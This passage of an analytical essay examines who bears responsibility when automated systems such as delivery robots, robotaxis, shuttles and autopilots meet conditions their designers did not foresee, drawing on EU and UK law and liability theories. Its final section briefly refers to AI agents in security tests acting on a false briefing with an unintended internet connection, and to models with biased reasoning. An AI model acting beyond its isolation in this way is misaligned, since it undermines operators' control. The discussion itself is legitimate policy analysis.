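The manufacturer's knowledge therefore has little effect on whether the pedestrian receives compensation, but it greatly affects what the manufacturer should have done beforehand. After the first fall, it should have told every customer to keep the robots inside in freezing weather and reported the accident if it was serious enough. It could then have sent an update that stops a robot from setting off below a set temperature, such as 3°C. The update needs only a thermometer or a weather feed, and it would have worked even if the supermarket never read the warning.

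If the manufacturer did not know, the next question is whether it should have. It received the logs, which would probably have shown the wheels slipping, so a monitoring plan that left them out would be hard to defend. Its ignorance would be easier to excuse in a negligence case if the earlier customers had never reported the falls and the logs recorded only completed deliveries, but it would still be liable for a defective robot.

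If the supermarket's own staff had seen the robots sliding for weeks, the supermarket would find it difficult to shift most of the cost to the manufacturer, even one that had kept quiet about the earlier falls.

The result is less fair if the supermarket tries to make the robots safer. Suppose it fits studded tyres without asking the manufacturer. The studs improve grip but could injure someone's foot. If the manufacturer's risk assessment did not cover this change, a court might call it a substantial modification, because it alters the robot's performance and creates a new hazard. The supermarket would then be liable as a manufacturer, except for damage related to parts that the tyres did not affect. It would avoid that liability by sending the unmodified robots out on ice, which is more dangerous. Getting the manufacturer's consent solves the problem, since an authorised modification remains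 within the manufacturer's control.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies mainly in Great Britain, establishes who is responsible for a self-driving road vehicle before any accident happens. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping it safe and legal whenever it drives itself. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, which gives the operational design domain legal force.

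On journeys where nobody is ready to take the controls, a separately licensed operator must detect problems and make sure that someone responds. This task overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco.

The Act calls anyone in the driving seat the *user-in-charge* and protects them from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. They must still take over when the vehicle asks them to and gives them enough time. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

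If the British approach applied to the delivery robot, ice would be outside its authorised circumstances. The authorised company would have to keep the robot within those circumstances, and a licensed operator would have to watch for problems. This is clearer than the EU's arrangement, in which the supermarket's duties depend on how the law classifies the robot. But the British system is largely untested, and in 2025 the government expected to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The new EU Directive will not apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland has to implement it by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

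### What remains unsettled

No court has yet applied the new Directive, and its central test sets no numerical threshold for safety. A pedestrian may be entitled to expect a robot to be as safe as a careful human courier, to be as safe as the best robot on the market, or only to stop when it cannot handle the conditions. The robot in the invented case fails all three standards, but one that slipped as rarely as a careful human courier would meet the first and might fail the second.

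The Directive may not cover a chat model's answers at all. It treats software as a product, but its recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. In the earlier example, an outdated chat model told a patient that she could combine two medicines. If a court treats that answer as the output of defective software, her claim looks strong, because the company could have updated the model or given it the current drug label. If the court treats the answer as information, she has no claim under the Directive. The first reading seems better for a model that composes an answer to her particular question, but the text does not settle the matter.

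Even on that reading, the Directive would leave many harms from outdated answers uncompensated. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, so the tenant who relied on an old notice period could not claim. The programmer who lost files to an outdated command could claim for family photographs, but not for files used at work.

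## Proposals for dividing responsibility

The manufacturer and the supermarket could each have kept the delivery robot off the ice. Lawyers and engineers have proposed several ways to divide responsibility in such cases. All of these proposals face the objection that the question of how to divide it has no real content, because anyone can redescribe a harm from a changed environment as the result of an incomplete specification.

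### The objection that every such harm is a design error

Entropic Thoughts objects that software does not fail. A failure is an event, such as a fan blade snapping, and nothing comparable happens to software, because it is pure design and always does what its programmers told it to do. On this view, any flaw that causes harm was there when the software was deployed.

The essay's examples include the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. A program that scanned network traffic for suspicious activity let everything through unchecked once its encryption keys expired. One could say that the program's environment changed when the keys expired, or that its designers chose the wrong response to expired keys. A critic can always give the second description, because a clause can be added to any specification to cover the condition that led to harm. On this view, "the environment changed"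 only means that the designers forgot a clause, and the long dispute over what caused the Ariane 5 explosion was mostly about words.

A changed environment does not by itself excuse anyone, but a specification can't cover every situation separately. Thirty yes-or-no conditions that a vehicle might meet, such as rain, roadworks or a dark traffic signal, can combine in more than a billion ways (2³⁰). Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ISO 21448 presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. They think existing standards only partly address the problems of driving in an open world.

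Adding some of the missing clauses would also be useless. The zoo turnstile cannot detect a child climbing over it, so no rule about coins and pushes will keep her out. The zoo needs a higher barrier or an attendant.

It is more useful to ask who could have foreseen or noticed the change, and how much effort that would have taken. At Equifax, someone could have looked up the expiry date and set a reminder. This suggests that responsibility lies with the staff who maintained the scanner, whatever the flaw is called. The essay similarly recommends finding the conditions that trigger a harmful behaviour and avoiding them.

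### Charging whoever could best weigh the risk

Courts often judge negligence with a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant was negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of an article from the *Yale Law Journal*, propose an easier question. The court need not decide whether the precaution was worth its cost. It asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", bears the loss even if it behaved reasonably.

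The older approach, under which careless victims recover nothing, can waste money. Suppose a factory can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim can prevent it for $50. The factory may skip its precaution and rely on the victim to take care, which avoids the accident but costs $45 more than necessary.

Their product examples are close to the problem of changed conditions. In one, a manufacturer forbids people to use its lawnmower on stony ground, but someone does, and a stone hits a passer-by. The manufacturer should still be liable, because people predictably mow stony ground whatever the manual says. But someone who drives the mower along a pavement is better placed than the manufacturer to judge that risk. A warning also does little good if people cannot act on it. If a medicine causes one user in a million to lose a leg, users who cannot tell whether they are at risk cannot weigh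 the danger, while the manufacturer can pay for research into a safer drug or a test. Once a reliable test is on sale and users have alternatives to the drug, responsibility may shift to the users.

Calabresi and Hirschoff's rule suits these harms well because it shifts responsibility as the parties' knowledge and options change. It is harder to apply when one party can judge the risk and another can act on it. At Dhahran, the Project Office had the data on the Patriot's clock, but only the crew could restart the computer. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that a court must then weigh the parties' advantages against each other.

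According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo rejects the whole approach. He argues that when technology is changing, courts cannot reliably determine what was foreseeable or which party could have avoided the harm more cheaply, so a simple rule of strict liability is better. Calabresi and Hirschoff have a partial answer, because comparing two parties is usually easier than measuring the costs of accidents and precautions. But when nobody foresaw the change, neither party could have weighed the risk. The best argument for holding the manufacturer liable in that case is that it can learn from all its customers' accidents. This is convincing for a company with thousands of robots in use, but much less so for one with 40.

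### Control across the whole organisation

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is more interested in preventing accidents than in deciding who is liable for them. In her view, an accident involves the whole organisation around a machine, including its managers and regulators, and tracing a chain of events back to one "root cause" leaves most of this out. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI.

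The controller of a hazardous process, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Leveson argues that accidents often occur when the controller's model does not match the process. The table applies these four conditions to the Patriot battery.

| | Project Office | Crew at Dhahran |
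|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the radar accurate | The same |
| Way to act | Only through messages and new software | Restart the computer in about a minute |
| Way to observe | Did not know how long each battery had been running | Could know how long theirs had |
| Model | Knew that long running shifted the range gate | Thought long running was harmless |

Neither had all four pieces. A warning that gave a number of hours would have supplied the one the crew lacked. Identifying that missing piece is more helpful than asking which of the two caused the miss.

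Dobbe draws similar lessons from a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. Federal investigators found that the system could not identify the lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either enable Autopilot to detect such lorries or restrict it to places where its errors cannot create a hazard.

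Leveson's approach is the best of the four for finding precautions, but it does not show how much each party should pay. Its list of everyone who could have imposed a limit may include half the organisation, and people who share responsibility that widely may each do nothing.

### A human driver's duty of care

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called "computer driver". If an automated vehicle drives in a way that would be negligent for a person, the people it injures could sue its manufacturer for negligence. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen) sets the standard at the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) stresses that the standard is a reasonable driver, who may be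 much better than the average one.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a good safety record does not excuse a particular harm, just as someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". On this view, Waymo could not answer a claim about a flooded road by citing its low rate of serious crashes. Koopman and Widen also think negligence law would settle everyday accidents more cheaply than product liability.

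The proposal works well where a careful person would have handled the changed conditions safely, for example by stopping at deep water or staying out of a coned-off lane. It also makes it harder to excuse harm as unforeseeable. In 2023, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath. The company portrayed this as a freak event. Koopman and Widen object to moving a car before locating the person it has just hit.

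*Operational Agency* (2026) also blames the developer, on the grounds that the car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian and the hazard was foreseeable. It treats the later recall as proof that the developer should have known. That argument is weak because the recall shows only what the developer had learned by then. Comparing the car with a human driver avoids this mistake, since people knew long before 2023 to look under the car.

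The comparison is much less useful for systems with no human equivalent, such as Ariane 5's inertial units. It also misses harms that arise when many systems behave the same way at once. A driver who hesitates at a dark traffic signal may not be negligent, but hundreds of Waymos hesitating blocked traffic in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen had warned in 2024 that a power cut affecting traffic signals could cause simultaneous failures across a fleet. The company that runs the fleet must have a duty to prevent such failures, in addition to the duty of care for each car.

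*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing law already allows courts to assign responsibility when an autonomous vehicle causes an accident. It concedes that some behaviour is hard to attribute to either the operator or the manufacturer, particularly when nobody can find a single design flaw.

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose additional rules for cars that share the driving with a person. They distinguish four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and specify when responsibility passes from the software to the human. They also limit when an occupant counts as partly at fault. Without such limits, they fear, manufacturers could use the complexity of the handover to avoid liability.

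### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why operators need protection from blame for accidents they could only partly control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the usual protection against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back.

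The stall warning behaved as designed in conditions where the design was harmful, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under the standards she cites, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is "the only possible malfunction".

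Operators are not always blamed for a system's failure. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects operators to become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they had little control over, mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

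Her article is about public perceptions, which she thinks can influence official reports and the law. It does not propose a rule for liability or show that operators are usually innocent. For example, the supermarket that sent robots onto ice saw the danger and could have kept them inside. At Knight Capital, by contrast, it would be easy to blame the technician who missed one server, even though managers had not provided a second check or an automatic stop.

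Calabresi's rule need not lead to the mistake Elish describes, even though the operator is often the last person who could have prevented the accident. Calabresi and Hirschoff criticise courts for assuming that people accepted a risk without asking whether they understood it and had a real choice. If courts asked those questions, the test would rarely make a pilot liable when the alarm was misleading and there were only four minutes to respond.

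When a car has no driver, the blame for a crash may fall on other road users. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that other drivers rear-end twice as often as ordinary cars. The driver behind is blamed every time, but the robotaxis' unexpected braking may be causing the extra crashes. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety figures to include all crashes, whoever was at fault.

### A shuttle bus and a concert hall

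These proposals all require some idea of what each party could have done. Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles in a business park, and a concert hall opens beside the route. On concert nights, crowds spill onto the road, which never happened when the developer tested the shuttles. Suppose also that the expected harm is €1,000 a night, mostly from a small chance of serious injury.

| Precaution | Fixed cost per year | Share of harm prevented | Lost service per concert night |
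|---|---|---|---|
| Wider specification: the developer trains and tests the shuttles for crowds | €100,000 | 90% | €0 |
| New sensor: a roadside camera detects crowds and pauses the shuttles | €20,000 | 80% | €200 |
| Hours rule: the company stops the shuttles at 7 p.m. on concert nights | €1,000 | 95% | €600 |

The yearly total for each precaution is

fixed cost + concert nights × (lost service + remaining harm)

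With 100 concerts, for example, the sensor costs €20,000 + 100 × (€200 + €200) = €60,000.

| | 10 concerts a year | 100 concerts a year | 300 concerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | €10,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| Wider specification | €101,000 | €110,000 | **€130,000** |
| New sensor | €24,000 | **€60,000** | €140,000 |
| Hours rule | **€7,500** | €66,000 | €196,000 |

The hours rule is cheapest when concerts are rare, because the company pays almost nothing for it when it isn't needed. Above 76 concerts a year, the sensor is cheaper, and from 267, redesigning the shuttles is worthwhile. The party best placed to prevent the harm therefore changes from the shuttle company to the developer as concerts become more common.

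It also depends on how many places have the problem. If three business parks with 100 concerts each share the cost of the redesign, each pays about €43,000 including the remaining harm, which is less than the sensor. A single shuttle company may not be able to see this, but the developer can.

If nobody foresaw the concerts, the company has no reason to choose any of these precautions. Stopping at 7 p.m. every evening would cost about €219,000 a year in lost service, over twice the harm from 100 concerts. A better general precaution is to end service for the evening after, say, three emergency stops and have staff look for the cause. If they find it after five concerts, the harm by then is at most about €5,000.

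How quickly each precaution can start also matters. The company can impose the hours rule the next day, but the sensor might take three months and the redesign a year. The hours rule would save €350 at each of the roughly 25 concerts held before the sensor is ready, or €8,750 in total. Similarly, after the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted its cars at once and worked on the software later.

These totals count a euro of lost fares and a euro of injury equally, although the company loses the fares and pedestrians suffer the injuries. With two concerts a year, doing nothing is cheapest, at €2,000 compared with €2,300 for the hours rule. But if a careful driver would avoid the crowd, a company that knowingly sends its shuttles through it would fail Widen and Koopman's test, and should, because the saving is only €300.

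### Precautions that fail together

The company might buy both the sensor and the redesign. The sensor misses 20 percent of the harm and the redesigned shuttles miss 10 percent, so the separate figures suggest that together they miss

0.20 × 0.10 = 2 percent

The 2 percent estimate is right only if the redesigned shuttles and the sensor fail independently, unlike Ariane 5's two inertial units. Suppose both depend on cameras that don't work in heavy rain, and a tenth of the harm occurs in heavy rain. If the redesigned shuttles miss only that tenth, and the sensor misses it too, together they still miss 10 percent, and the company has paid for a sensor that prevents no additional harm.

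Adding the hours rule to the redesign would do much better, because the rule uses a concert calendar and works in any weather. If calendar errors are unrelated to rain, the two together miss only 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent.

When a developer and an operator each assume that the other will watch for changes in the environment, they provide less protection together than either would alone.

### Systems that can notice a change themselves

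Unlike a shuttle's brakes, an AI agent can reason about whether its surroundings match its instructions. It is often the only party seeing the evidence at the time, as Claude was in the security tests, when nobody was watching. Noticing a mismatch may also take it very little effort. Koopman and Widen already give automated vehicles a similar task. By default, the vehicle itself must avoid operating outside its design domain and respond safely if something forces it out.

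It therefore makes sense to give such a system part of the duty to notice, meaning that its developer specifies, trains and tests this behaviour. An agent that ignores clear signs of a false briefing then violates its specification. But the agent cannot pay compensation, and a judgment against it would not give it the financial incentive that Calabresi's rule gives a company to take care. Elish similarly considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that contributes to justice.

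The agent's duty does not replace the operator's. Suppose that one test run in 1,000 has an accidental internet connection, and that the agent notices and stops 90 percent of the time. In 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic first searched, about 14 would still go wrong. The operator could prevent nearly all of them by checking the isolation beforehand, without relying on the agent's judgement. The agent may also share the operator's false assumption, since the operator wrote the briefing.

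If the agent's duty excused the operator, companies could blame "the model" for tests they had set up badly. This would reverse Elish's crumple zone, with the technology absorbing blame to protect people. Anthropic's second diagnosis avoided this because it added the models' biased reasoning to the list of causes without removing the open connection.

An agent that notices a problem also needs someone to tell. Under Widen and Koopman's approach to shared driving, a person has to intervene only when they could reasonably know that they should. This suggests a fair rule for agents, in which the operator becomes responsible for responding once the agent has given a clear warning. It is the operator's fault if nobody is assigned to read these warnings, as nobody at Knight was assigned to read its 97 emails. The operator also has to give the agent a safe way to wait or stop until someone answers.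 Similarly, European law already requires companies to suspend their use of a high-risk AI system if following the instructions for use may create a risk.
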